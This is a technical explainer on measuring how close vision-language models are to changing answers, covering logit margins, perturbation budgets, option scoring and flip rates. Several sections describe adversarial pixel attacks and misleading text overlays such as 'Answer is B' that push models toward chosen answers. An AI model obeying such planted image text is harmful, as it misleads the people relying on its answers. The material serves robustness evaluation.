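# Measuring how close vision-language models are to changing their answers: answer margins and flip rates under adversarial perturbation

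## How a vision-language model chooses an answer, and what it means to be near a boundary

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. In most benchmarks, the input text is a question about the image and the output is an answer, such as "yes", "no", a letter from a list of options, or a short phrase. The model gives each possible answer a score and chooses the one with the highest score. The margin is the score of one option minus the score of a competing option. When a change to the image or text gives a different option the highest score, the model's answer changes, which researchers call an answer flip.

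When a vision-language model answers correctly, its score for that answer may be far above the next-highest score or barely above it. Two models with the same benchmark result may therefore differ greatly in how easily a smudged lens or a misleading caption changes their answers.

### From image to answer

A language model represents each token, which in text is a word or piece of a word, as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image has to be converted to the same form. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides a typical VLM into a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model. The encoder usually cuts the image into small squares, or patches, and turns each one into a vector. It then refines these vectors through attention, an operation in which every vector takes in information from the others. As *From Pixels to Prompts*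 (2026) describes, each visual token then carries both local detail and some information about the whole scene. The projector converts the refined vectors to the length the language model uses, and the language model processes these visual tokens together with the tokens of the question.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model, divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Averaging over neighbouring patches leaves 256 visual tokens, each covering 56 × 56 pixels. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes another open-weight family that researchers often test. Its encoder accepts images of varying resolution, so the number of tokens varies too, and a small network merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token. In either design, shifting a picture by two pixels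 moves some of its content across patch edges, so the encoder receives different patches even though a viewer sees the same picture.

After the language model has processed the whole sequence, its last layer turns the vector at the final position into a prediction of the next token, a step that the *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) sets out for a model built on the Qwen3.5 backbone. The prediction starts as one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

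$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$, and the sum runs over all the options. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are the only options, with logits of 3 and 1. The probability of "yes" is then about 0.88. Adding 10 to both logits would leave it at 0.88, because it depends only on the difference between them. Large differences in logits can give nearly equal probabilities. A gap of 5 gives 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. This is one reason to measure gaps in logits or log-probabilities.

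Evaluators use different methods to get from such scores to a choice. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) puts the question and its options into the prompt, computes the log-probability of each option given the image and the prompt, and takes the option with the highest value. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write out its reasoning and then maps the final text to an option. With written reasoning, the texts that lead to different answers can diverge long before the answer. In one robot scene, Qwen3-VL-8B produced identical text for a photograph and a slightly re-exposed copy until one version continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task". The two texts then recommended different actions.

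### The decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two options tie for the highest score. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) defines it for image classifiers, which sort images into fixed classes. An input lies on the boundary of a class when that class's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes.

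In the simplest case, a model chooses between two answers. Suppose it is asked "Is there a dog in the picture?" about two photographs, one of a dog on a lawn and one of a dog half hidden behind a sofa, and correctly answers "yes" to both. For the lawn photo, "yes" scores 5.0 and "no" scores 1.0, so "yes" has a margin of 4.0 and a probability of 0.98. For the sofa photo, the scores are 3.1 and 2.9, so the margin is only 0.2 and the probability is 0.55. If every possible image were a point on a map, with a boundary between the "yes" and "no" regions, both photos would be on the "yes" side, but the sofa photo would be almost on the boundary. If darkening both photos slightly took 0.5 off each margin, the lawn photo would still have a margin of 3.5, but the sofa photo's margin would fall to −0.3 and the model's answer would change to "no".

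Accuracy counts one correct answer for each of the original photographs, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Comparisons between whole models have the same limitation. Jung and colleagues tested two closed models on M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning over images. On the original images, GPT-5.5 answered 93.2% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 91.8%. The researchers then shifted the exposure of the images slightly, with 15 random draws per image. The flip rate was 9.6% for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Accuracy was still some guide to flip rate, since two smaller open models with accuracies of 68.3% and 47.8% had much higher flip rates (47.6% and 62.4%). But nobody could have predicted a more than twofold difference in flip rate between the closed models from a 1.4-point gap in accuracy.

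These rates measure how often answers changed, not how close the scores were before the exposure changed. A flip alone does not prove that the scores were close.

### Two distances that share a name

"Close to the boundary" can mean that the scores are nearly equal, or that a small change to the image would flip the answer. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that authors use the word "margin" interchangeably for gaps between output scores, distances in the input and distances in a network's hidden layers. Xu and colleagues use "margin" alone only for the distance in the input and call the gap between scores the "logit margin". Anyone comparing papers therefore has to check which quantity each one reports.

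The margin is a gap between scores, and its unit is the logit or the log-probability. The input distance is the size of the smallest image change that flips the answer, and its unit is the pixel value. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, write the second quantity as

$$d_{\text{in}}(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}(x)\}$$

where $x$ is the image, $\delta$ is the change, $\hat{y}$ is the chosen answer and "inf" stands for the smallest size that the changes can approach. The margin of a short answer takes little more than a normal run of the model. The exact input distance is out of reach for deep networks in general. What an evaluator can do is search for a nearby image that flips the answer. The distance to that image is an upper bound, because a closer one may exist.

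What connects the two quantities is how steeply the scores change as the pixels change. Take two more invented photographs. A street scene has a margin of 4 logits, and for every 1/255 of the brightness range by which all the pixels may move, a well-chosen change takes 1 logit off. Its input distance is 4/255. A kitchen scene has a margin of only 1 logit but loses just 0.1 per step, so its input distance is 10/255. An attacker who may move each pixel by 8/255 can flip the street scene, which had the larger margin, and not the kitchen scene. (The example assumes a constant slope, which real networks have at best over short distances.)

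How often this reversal happens depends on the model. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated input distances for 10,000 test images per model, using image classifiers trained against adversarial attacks. In most of these classifiers, the ranking by logit margin closely followed the ranking by input distance, with correlations of up to 0.86, but in two it did not. Because the images were small and the models were not VLMs, the result is a reason to try the margin as a stand-in for input distance in VLMs, but not to assume that it works.

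In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contained two monarch butterflies. The model answered "yes", but when the image was shifted two pixels to the left, it answered "no". Across a range of such shifts, the probability made large jumps rather than merely wavering around 0.5. The example does not establish that the image had a tiny input distance, because two pixels is a measure of displacement rather than of change in pixel values. Along a sharp edge, such a shift can turn a dark pixel into a bright one, which is a large change in pixel values even if hardly anyone would notice it.

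### Perturbations and their budgets

A perturbation changes the image or the accompanying text without changing the correct answer. Whether the correct answer stays the same needs checking for each question. For example, Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that rotating the image can change the correct answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?".

Researchers use three main kinds of perturbation:

- Ordinary image changes arise in normal use without an attacker, such as blur, compression, a shift in exposure or a slight rotation.
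- Misleading text is wording that gives no valid evidence for the answer, either drawn onto the image as a text overlay (for example "Answer 'No'") or inserted into the prompt, as when Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, added unrelated passages and introduced them as possibly describing the image.
- Optimised pixel changes come from an algorithm that searches for the adjustment most likely to make a particular model give a different answer.

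Tests with ordinary changes or misleading text usually draw from a fixed set, and the resulting flip rate applies to that set. An optimised attack searches for the worst case, so there must be a limit on how much it can change the picture; otherwise it could replace the picture entirely.

The usual limit is a perturbation budget in the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images often store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. As *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains, the norm limits how much each pixel changes but not how many pixels change, so an attack may alter all of them. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*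 (2026) describes the budget as an independent limit on each pixel, so changing the sky by less than the limit does not allow a bigger change to a face.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives the classic explanation of how such small steps can decide an answer. It uses a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, each by the full budget, the small effects add up. A colour image of 896 × 896 pixels has about 2.4 million values. If each has a weight of 0.0001 or −0.0001, a coordinated change of 8/255 per value moves the score by roughly 7.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.005. A VLM is far from linear, but the arithmetic shows why resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to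 an optimised attack.

The budget is also a poor guide to what people notice. Brightening a picture by 10% raises a pixel value from 200 to 220, well over the 8/255 limit, but few viewers would mind. Flip rates for ordinary changes and for attacks at 8/255 therefore can't be compared on a single scale of severity.

### Who needs the measurement

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) names autonomous driving, medical diagnostic support and document processing as areas where VLMs are already coming into use. Cameras in these areas produce images with noise, rain, motion blur and compression artefacts, whereas accuracy benchmarks mostly contain clean images. A ranking of models on clean images may not hold on degraded ones, so a company that expects blurred scans should test models on blurred scans before choosing one.

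Operators of a running system need to know which individual answers a person should check. Ngnawé and colleagues argue that attacking every new input would take too long for this purpose, which makes a score from a single run attractive. Repeating the question on altered inputs is slower but can also help. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured accuracy of about 79% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, a benchmark of simple questions about natural images. Accuracy was 88% on questions whose answer stayed the same under all the visual changes. It was 91% where the answer also stayed the same when the question was rephrased and translated, though only 43% of the questions passed that filter. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning sign, but about 9% of the most stable answers were still wrong.

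Developers need this measurement to find out whether their defences work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) asks evaluators to attack a defence within its stated threat model, meaning the kinds and sizes of change it is meant to withstand. An effective defence must hold against every attack within those limits, so one successful attack is enough to show that it fails. An unsuccessful attack may only mean that the attack was weak. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compared models at a fixed budget of 8/255 but favoured curves that trace accuracy over many budgets, because results at one budget may not show how a model performs at smaller or larger ones. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) builds on this idea by ranking defences with attacks that search for the smallest successful change, so no single budget has to be chosen in advance.

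## Computing the margin between answer options

Computing a margin involves fixing the prompt, scoring each answer option, and subtracting one score from another. The choices made at each step can change the size of the margin and sometimes its sign.

### Scoring the options

The prompt is everything the model receives before its answer: the image, the question, any list of options, the instruction on how to reply and the markers that open the model's turn. Only the perturbed part should differ between the clean run and the perturbed run. Otherwise the score shift mixes the effects of the perturbation and of different wording.

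To score an option, the evaluator appends it to the prompt and reads the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens. This technique is called teacher forcing, and the model writes no text of its own. The score is the conditional log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

$$\ell(a \mid x, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log P(a_t \mid x, q, a_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ is the text of the prompt, $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $a_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. If the answer "fire truck" has two tokens, and the model gives "fire" a probability of 0.5 and "truck" a probability of 0.8 after "fire", the log-likelihood is log 0.5 + log 0.8, or about −0.92. When the options are single letters, one run of the model gives all their scores, but full-text options must each be scored as a separate sequence.

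The same word can have different tokens, depending on capital letters and leading spaces. Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026), in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether statements about images were true. They added up the probabilities of "True", "true" and "TRUE", including versions with a leading space, then took the logarithm, and did the same for "False".

Ignoring such variants can ruin a measurement. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, found that Gemma3 would write "No" while giving almost no probability to "no", the form they were scoring. They instead began the model's reply with "The answer is" and scored the option as a continuation. In the 90 examples they checked, the median combined probability of the two candidate answers, measured at the first token where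 they differed, rose from about 0.00000003 to 0.595.

The margin alone would not have revealed the problem. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a log-probability margin of 1.1, and so do probabilities of 0.000006 and 0.000002, but in the second case the model would almost never write either answer. The combined probability of all the options is therefore worth recording alongside the margin.

### Which two options to compare

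Suppose a model assigns the four options of a question logits of 4.0 for A, 2.5 for B, 1.0 for C and 0.0 for D. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.77, 0.17, 0.04 and 0.01. If A is correct, its logit margin is 1.5 over B and 4.0 over D. If a paper reports "the margin" without naming the pair, it could be either number.

Let $s(o)$ be the score of option $o$, $o^*$ the option the model chooses, $y$ the correct option, and $d$ a wrong option that an attacker picks in advance.

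$$m_{\text{pred}} = s(o^*) - \max_{o \neq o^*} s(o)$$

$$m_{\text{correct}} = s(y) - \max_{o \neq y} s(o)$$

$$m_{\text{named}} = s(y) - s(d)$$

The table applies them to the example, first with A as the correct answer and then with C. In both cases, the model chooses A and the attacker's target is D.

| Margin | A is correct | C is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted option minus runner-up | A − B = 1.5 | A − B = 1.5 |
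| Correct option minus strongest wrong option | A − B = 1.5 | C − A = −3.0 |
| Correct option minus named option D | A − D = 4.0 | C − D = 1.0 |

An operator can compute the margin between the predicted answer and the runner-up on live inputs, because it needs no answer key. This margin is never negative on the input used to compute it, and it does not show whether the answer is right. Wani and colleagues use this definition in their formula, but elsewhere they describe the margin as the gap between the correct answer and the top wrong one, which is the same only when the model is right.

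Recomputing the margin between the predicted answer and the runner-up after a perturbation can hide a flip. If A leads B by 1.5 on the clean image and B leads A by 1.5 on the perturbed one, the margin is 1.5 both times. To detect the flip, the evaluator should keep the top two options from the clean image and compute A minus B on both images, which gives 1.5 and then −1.5, a change of 3.0. With more than two options, the evaluator should also check whether a third now scores higher than both.

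The margin of correct minus strongest wrong option is the natural choice for measuring accuracy under attack, because its sign shows whether the model is right. In an untargeted attack, it compares the correct answer with the adversarial option. The margin of correct minus named option suits a targeted attack, but it can be positive when the model is already wrong, as the last row of the table shows.

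A large margin against the named option also doesn't protect the answer. Suppose an attack aimed at D lowers A by 2.0 and raises D by 1.5 without changing B or C. The logits for A, B, C and D become 2.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The gap between A and D has shrunk from 4.0 to 0.5, but the model now answers B. Lowering A alone could never produce D, because B takes the lead once A has lost more than 1.5. D must beat B and C as well as A. Anyone who checks only whether the model answered D would record a failed attack and miss the harmful flip.

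### Yes/no questions and CLIP-type models

For a yes/no question, the usual margin is the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". It is positive when the model answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. Wani and colleagues use it on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in an image. On images where the model had wrongly reported an object, they found that perturbations pushed the margin towards "no", and it averaged about −0.96 at the flips. A negative value here means the flip corrected the model's answer. Reversing the sign on every question whose correct answer is "no" gives the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one.

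Measuring the margin for each option separately is different from measuring the margin between options. For a photograph of rice and meat, Pasa and colleagues measured a true-minus-false margin of 5.12 for the correct statement, which mentioned Middle Eastern cuisine, and 4.62 for a wrong statement about Indian cuisine. The model's output strongly favored "true" for both statements, but their margins differed by only 0.5.

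CLIP-type models, which match images with captions and do not write answers, need another definition. They convert the image and each caption into vectors and compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, define the margin as

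$$m_{\cos} = c_y - \max_{k \neq y} c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the cosine similarity between the image and caption $k$, and $y$ marks the correct caption. This is correct minus strongest wrong option, measured in cosine similarity instead of logits. The numbers look tiny beside logit margins, but the model multiplies the similarities by a learned factor before applying softmax. With a factor of 100, a cosine margin of 0.03 becomes a gap of 3 logits, and between two captions that means a probability of about 0.95 for the correct one.

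### Letters or full answers

An evaluator can score the letter of an option or its full text. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, distinguish three formats in their study of text-only language models:

- In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the evaluator scores the letters.
- In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores each full answer as a continuation.
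- In the hybrid format, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the evaluator scores the full answers.

Option letters take little compute to score and all have the same length. However, the model must also match each option to its letter, so a low score for "B" may come from that matching and not from the image. The cloze format avoids letters but doesn't show the model the alternatives. If the options are "dog" and "poodle", the model may give most of its probability to "dog" because the prompt doesn't indicate that the breed is wanted.

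Qian and colleagues found that the cloze format gave a more informative signal for small models early in training, while the multiple-choice format became increasingly competitive for larger models. They also ranked six Norwegian models of 2 billion parameters under two complete evaluation setups. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (−1 would be a perfect reversal). The setups differed in format, length correction, metric, rescaling and averaging, so the reversal can't be attributed to format alone. Still, it shows that which model appears better may depend on choices that many papers mention only in an appendix.

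An evaluator must score both answers in a margin in the same format, whether letters or text. Otherwise, the difference between the scores reflects the format as well as the content. To avoid this, *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), which studies how VLMs revise their answers, scores two candidates as letters when both have valid letters and as text otherwise.

### Answer length

Full answers rarely have the same number of tokens. Each extra token adds a negative number to the log-likelihood, so a plain sum tends to favour short answers. Suppose one answer has two tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and another has five tokens with an average of −0.6. The sums are −2.0 and −3.0, so the short answer leads by 1.0. If we compare averages instead, the long answer leads by 0.4. The choice between sums and averages can therefore change the sign of the margin, even with the same image and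 model.

Averaging over tokens is common. Barua and colleagues do it, as does *Recompute or Reuse?*, and *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) reports length-normalised scores for mathematics questions. Qian and colleagues also test dividing by the number of characters and a correction called pointwise mutual information (PMI), which subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question. In a VLM, the evaluator can estimate this prior without the image. A PMI margin then measures how much more the image and question raise the log-probability of one answer than that of the other. A researcher studying visual evidence may want this measure, but it does not determine which answer the model writes.

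Scoring option letters removes the arithmetic advantage of short answers, but not a model's learned preference for long ones. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) showed this in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the options so that the correct description was about half as long as the wrong ones, or about twice as long. On bird photographs, with the species names left out of the options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 64.9% of the time when all the descriptions were long. Its accuracy fell to 26.6% when the correct one was shorter and rose to 93.4% when it was longer. In one example, the model gave the letter of a long wrong option a probability of 0.65 and the letter of the short correct option 0.31, a log-probability margin of about −0.74.

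The corrections moved errors from one group of questions to the other. With PMI, accuracy on the bird questions was 46.5% when the correct answer was short and 74.5% when it was long. With full length normalisation, it was 41.9% and 85.8%. Average accuracy over the two groups improved by only 0.5 points with PMI and 3.85 points with full length normalisation.

The length-normalisation result is also hard to reconcile with the formula that Atabuzzaman and colleagues print, which divides an option's log-probability by its length raised to a power α. Because log-probabilities are negative, a larger α can only favour longer options. Yet accuracy when the correct answer was short rose from 30.5% with α at 0.1 to 41.9% with α at 1. Before relying on a correction like this, an evaluator should check on a few questions which way it moves the scores. Writing options of similar length is safer than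 any of the corrections.

### Option order

Models often choose a different answer when the options are shuffled, even though the correct answer stays the same. In *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on three benchmarks and found their answers sensitive to the order of the options and the order of image and text.

In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023) reordered the answer options and counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every order. On SEED-Bench, a benchmark of questions about images, this reduced the accuracy of LLaVA-13B from 44.0% to 13.7% and that of InstructBLIP-13B from 53.7% to 28.8%. Zong and colleagues compare such results with a chance level of 25%, but this baseline is too high, because a model that guessed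 afresh each time would almost never get all 24 orders right.

The simplest cause is a fixed preference for a position. Suppose that in the four-option example, the first position adds 1.0 to the logit of the option listed there. Option A's logit of 4.0 then consists of 3.0 for its content and 1.0 for its position. If B's text moves to the first position, its logit is 3.5 and that of A's text is 3.0, so the model gets the question wrong.

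Averaging over rotations removes this kind of bias. The evaluator moves the options round in a circle until each has stood once in every position, then averages the scores that each option's text received:

$$\bar s(o) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{r=1}^{K} s\big(\text{label of } o \text{ in rotation } r\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of options. In the example, each option gets the bonus in one rotation out of four, so every average rises by 0.25. The averages for A and B are 3.25 and 2.75, and the margin is 0.5, the true difference in content. The original order had given 1.5.

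Pasa and colleagues used three rotations for their three statements. On 1,000 English test questions, the system chose the statements originally listed first, second and third 324, 352 and 324 times, respectively, which suggests little positional preference remained. The full procedure, which also scored each statement on its own, took six runs per question and about 4.2 seconds on one NVIDIA L4 graphics card.

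Rotating the options can't cancel every effect of their order, because rotation covers only four of the 24 possible orders of four options. In those four, each option keeps the same neighbours if the last option is treated as next to the first. Zong and colleagues argue that models also respond to the arrangement of the wrong options, based on tests of eight text-only models on the knowledge benchmark MMLU. For example, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B ranged from 30.7% to 60.0% depending on where they placed the correct answer, but it answered only 6.2% of questions correctly in every order. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a simple preference for one position lowers accuracy most when the strongest wrong option is there, and fixing only the position of the correct answer does not isolate that case.

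An averaged margin describes the answer chosen by the whole rotation procedure, which may differ from the answer to any single prompt. If users will see the options in one fixed order, the margin in that order matters too. In either case, the clean and perturbed runs need to use the same option orders, or the effect of a change in order could be mistaken for an effect of the perturbation.

### Logits, probabilities and closed models

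For single-token options in the same prompt, it makes no difference whether the margin is in logits or log-probabilities. Softmax subtracts the same normalising term from both options, and the term cancels. In the four-option example, log 0.77 minus log 0.17 is 1.5, apart from rounding, just like 4.0 minus 2.5. For longer answers, the normalising term depends on the tokens already in place, so it no longer cancels, and evaluators should use log-probabilities. An average over tokens is in different units from a sum, so a threshold such as "below 1.0" doesn't carry over from one to the other. (Nor does it automatically carry over from one model to another.)

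Differences between plain probabilities are a poor substitute because they depend partly on the other options. In the example, A leads B by 0.60, but raising the logit of C would shrink that lead without changing the relative odds of A and B. Qian and colleagues make a related distinction between the correct answer's probability among everything the model could write and its share among the listed options. If a competing option becomes less likely while the correct answer's probability stays the same, only the correct answer's share rises.

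Closed models often provide too little information for any of these calculations. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* ranks log-likelihoods for open-weight models but uses generated answers for closed models, whose probabilities are not accessible. Comparing open-weight with closed models therefore also compares two methods of reading an answer.

Some interfaces return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. If A is listed at −0.2, the lowest listed value is −5.0, and D is missing, then the log-probability of D is at most −5.0, so the margin of A over D is at least 4.8.

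Where an interface returns only text, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 80 of 100 answers are A and 20 are B, the estimated margin is log(80/20), or about 1.4. This works only if the model samples from its full distribution at temperature 1, the setting at which sampling follows the model's own probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the gaps between logits double before sampling, so the estimate is too large. Counting also can't distinguish a large margin from a much larger one. If all 100 answers are A, the data fit any margin above roughly 3.5.

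### Whether the scored answer is the model's answer

Wani and colleagues scored four sizes of Qwen3-VL on SEED-Bench by log-likelihood. Accuracy was 61.7% for the model with 2 billion parameters (2B), 65.4% for the 4B model, 65.7% for the 8B model and 44.1% for the 32B model. The last figure is an implausible measure of the 32B model's ability, since that model outperforms the 8B model on most benchmarks when both write out their answers.

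All four models ran at the same numerical precision, so Wani and colleagues rule out precision as the cause of the low figure. They attribute it to the scoring method but do not establish what went wrong, and they do not rest their conclusions on the 32B model. Their prompt template lists the options with letters but puts the option text in the answer slot, and their formula does not correct for length. A model that assigns most of its probability to replies that are a letter, or that begin with a phrase such as "The answer is", could give all the option texts very low probabilities, and their ranking could then depend on wording and length. This is only a hypothesis, but it is easy to test by adding up the options' probabilities, as in the Gemma3 case, or by scoring the letters instead.

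The smaller models need the check as well. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, the same method gave accuracies of 35.9% for the 2B model and 43.7% for the 8B model, far below what they achieve with written answers. The scoring can therefore be faulty even when accuracy rises with model size as expected. If the scored option is often not the one the model would give, the margins and any flip rates computed from them will often measure the wrong choice.

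Barua and colleagues tested the match directly. Each question came with an image that supported one answer and a passage that supported another, such as a photograph of a blue sky with a text calling it grey. Their margin is the score of the text-supported answer minus the score of the image-supported one, with each score averaged over tokens. They took 100 examples from each of three datasets and presented every example at 36 combinations of image blur and text scrambling. Four models reasoned freely, in up to 512 tokens, and ended with the letter of their answer.

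Each question appeared twice, with the letters swapped. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the model gave the same answer both times and checked whether the sign of the margin matched that answer. The last three columns of the table split these pairs into thirds by the absolute value of the margin.

| Model | Pairs retained | Match overall | Smallest margins | Middle third | Largest margins |
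|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 79.9% | 81.3% | 67.1% | 82.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.0% | 82.0% | 68.6% | 85.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | 76.7% | 79.5% | 63.7% | 83.4% | 91.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 78.1% | 75.3% | 62.8% | 81.3% | 81.8% |

Barua and colleagues consider the margin an acceptable proxy for the generated answer, particularly when it is large. That seems fair for three of the four models. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, even the largest margins favored a different answer from the generated one in nearly one case out of five. In the smallest third of margins, the two answers matched at most 68.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Small margins matter most in a study of answers near the decision boundary, and they are also where the margin least reliably predicts the generated answer.

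The overall figures probably overstate how well the method works, because they exclude the fifth to a quarter of pairs where swapping the letters changed the answer, and those pairs are likely to include many close calls. The test also gave the model room to reason and had it choose between lettered options, rather than reading its probabilities for two short phrases. Either change could explain a mismatch.

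To measure the margin of a reasoning model's final choice, an evaluator can let the model reason first and then score the options. *Recompute or Reuse?* closes any unfinished reasoning section, appends "Final answer:" and then scores both candidates, so that the wording just before the answer is identical in every condition. The resulting margin differs from next-token margins measured during the reasoning. It also depends on the reasoning the model happened to write, so a second attempt at the same question may produce a different margin.

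## Counting answer flips

Counting flips requires only a model's answers to the clean input and each perturbed version, so it also works for closed models whose scores are unavailable. Calculating a flip rate requires further decisions, such as what counts as a flip. In one experiment below, the same answers give a rate of 6.6% or 19.2%, depending on that definition.

### Flips per input and per image

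Wani and colleagues use two rates. The instance flip rate (IFR) is the share of all perturbed inputs on which the model's answer differs from its answer to the clean input. Image vulnerability (IV) is the share of images for which at least one perturbed version flips the answer.

$$\text{IFR} = \frac{\sum_{x \in X} \sum_{x' \in V(x)} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x') \neq \hat{y}(x)]}{\sum_{x \in X} |V(x)|}$$

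$$\text{IV} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x') \neq \hat{y}(x) \text{ for some } x' \in V(x)]$$

Here $X$ is the set of clean images, $V(x)$ is the set of perturbed versions of image $x$, $\hat{y}$ is the chosen answer, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If ten images have eight perturbed versions each, and four of those 80 versions flip the answer, the instance flip rate is 5%. Image vulnerability is 10% if all four flips come from one image and 40% if they come from four different images.

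Image vulnerability grows with the number of versions, because each new version gives the answer another chance to flip and can't undo an earlier flip. The results for Qwen3-VL-2B on SEED-Bench show how much this matters.

| Perturbation | Versions per image | Instance flip rate | Image vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 8 | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Rescaling | 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| All six types together | about 24 | 7.9% | 37.6% |

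Rescaling has a higher instance flip rate than shifting but less than half the image vulnerability. Wani and colleagues shifted each image eight times and rescaled it only once, so shifting had more chances to change an answer.

If the answer flipped independently on each version with probability $p$, image vulnerability over $k$ versions would be $1-(1-p)^k$. For eight shifts at 6.2%, that would be 40%, but the observed value is 16.8%, so the flips cluster on certain images. Images with at least one flip averaged about three flips across their eight shifts.

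Some studies report only a rate of the second kind. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) present Facet-Probe, an audit that reorders parts of a prompt, such as the answer options, retrieved passages or images. They count a question as flipped if six orderings produce more than one answer. The flip rates of their 18 models, averaged over five kinds of reordering, ranged from 13% to 62%. As they point out, adding orderings can raise the flip rate but not lower it, so these figures are comparable only with other rates from six orderings.

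### Harmful, helpful and other flips

A harmful flip goes from correct to wrong, and a helpful flip goes from wrong to correct. With three or more options, a model can also move from one wrong answer to another. If $N$ is the number of perturbed inputs, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{n_{\text{helpful}} - n_{\text{harmful}}}{N}$$

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{n_{\text{helpful}} + n_{\text{harmful}} + n_{\text{wrong to wrong}}}{N}$$

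where $n_{\text{wrong to wrong}}$ counts only changes to a different wrong answer. Helpful and harmful flips cancel in the first formula and add up in the second.

Wani and colleagues shifted about 3,500 images sideways by up to 16 pixels, producing 27,944 perturbed inputs. The answer went from correct to wrong on 694 of these and from wrong to correct on 618. The net loss of 76 correct answers lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 points, although 1,312 inputs (4.7%) changed correctness. The reported flip rate of 6.2% also includes changes between wrong answers, which would account for the remaining 1.5 points, or roughly 420 inputs. This estimate is rough because the flip rate averages four runs on different images, while the counts come from a single set.

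An evaluation that reports only accuracy would miss nearly all of these changes. Saxena and colleagues, for example, report drops in accuracy, and one of their summary figures treats a mild corruption as benign if accuracy falls by no more than one point. The sideways shifts would count as benign under that rule, even though they changed whether almost one answer in twenty was correct.

When a perturbation promotes one particular answer, the evaluator should count flips to that answer separately and compare them with a control. Dessai (2026), in *GradeTrap*, showed three VLMs images of questions with two defensible answers. The image gave the model's usual answer as a student's response and the other answer on a card. When the card's heading was "Alternative answer", the models chose the answer on the card in 5.4% of trials. When the heading presented it as the official answer key, they chose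 it in 24.9%. The effect of the heading is the difference of 19.5 points, not the full 24.9%. (Neither answer was wrong, so these were not harmful flips, but a test with a wrong answer on the card would need the same control.)

### All inputs or only those first answered correctly

The table applies several definitions to the sideways shifts and to text overlays such as "Answer is B". Every row except the first uses the counts from the single set of images.

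| Measure | Sideways shift | Text overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Any flip, out of all inputs | 6.2% | 19.2% |
| Change in correctness, out of all inputs | 4.7% | 15.0% |
| Harmful flips, out of all inputs | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| Harmful flips, out of inputs first answered correctly | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| Helpful flips, out of inputs first answered wrongly | 5.8% | 22.0% |
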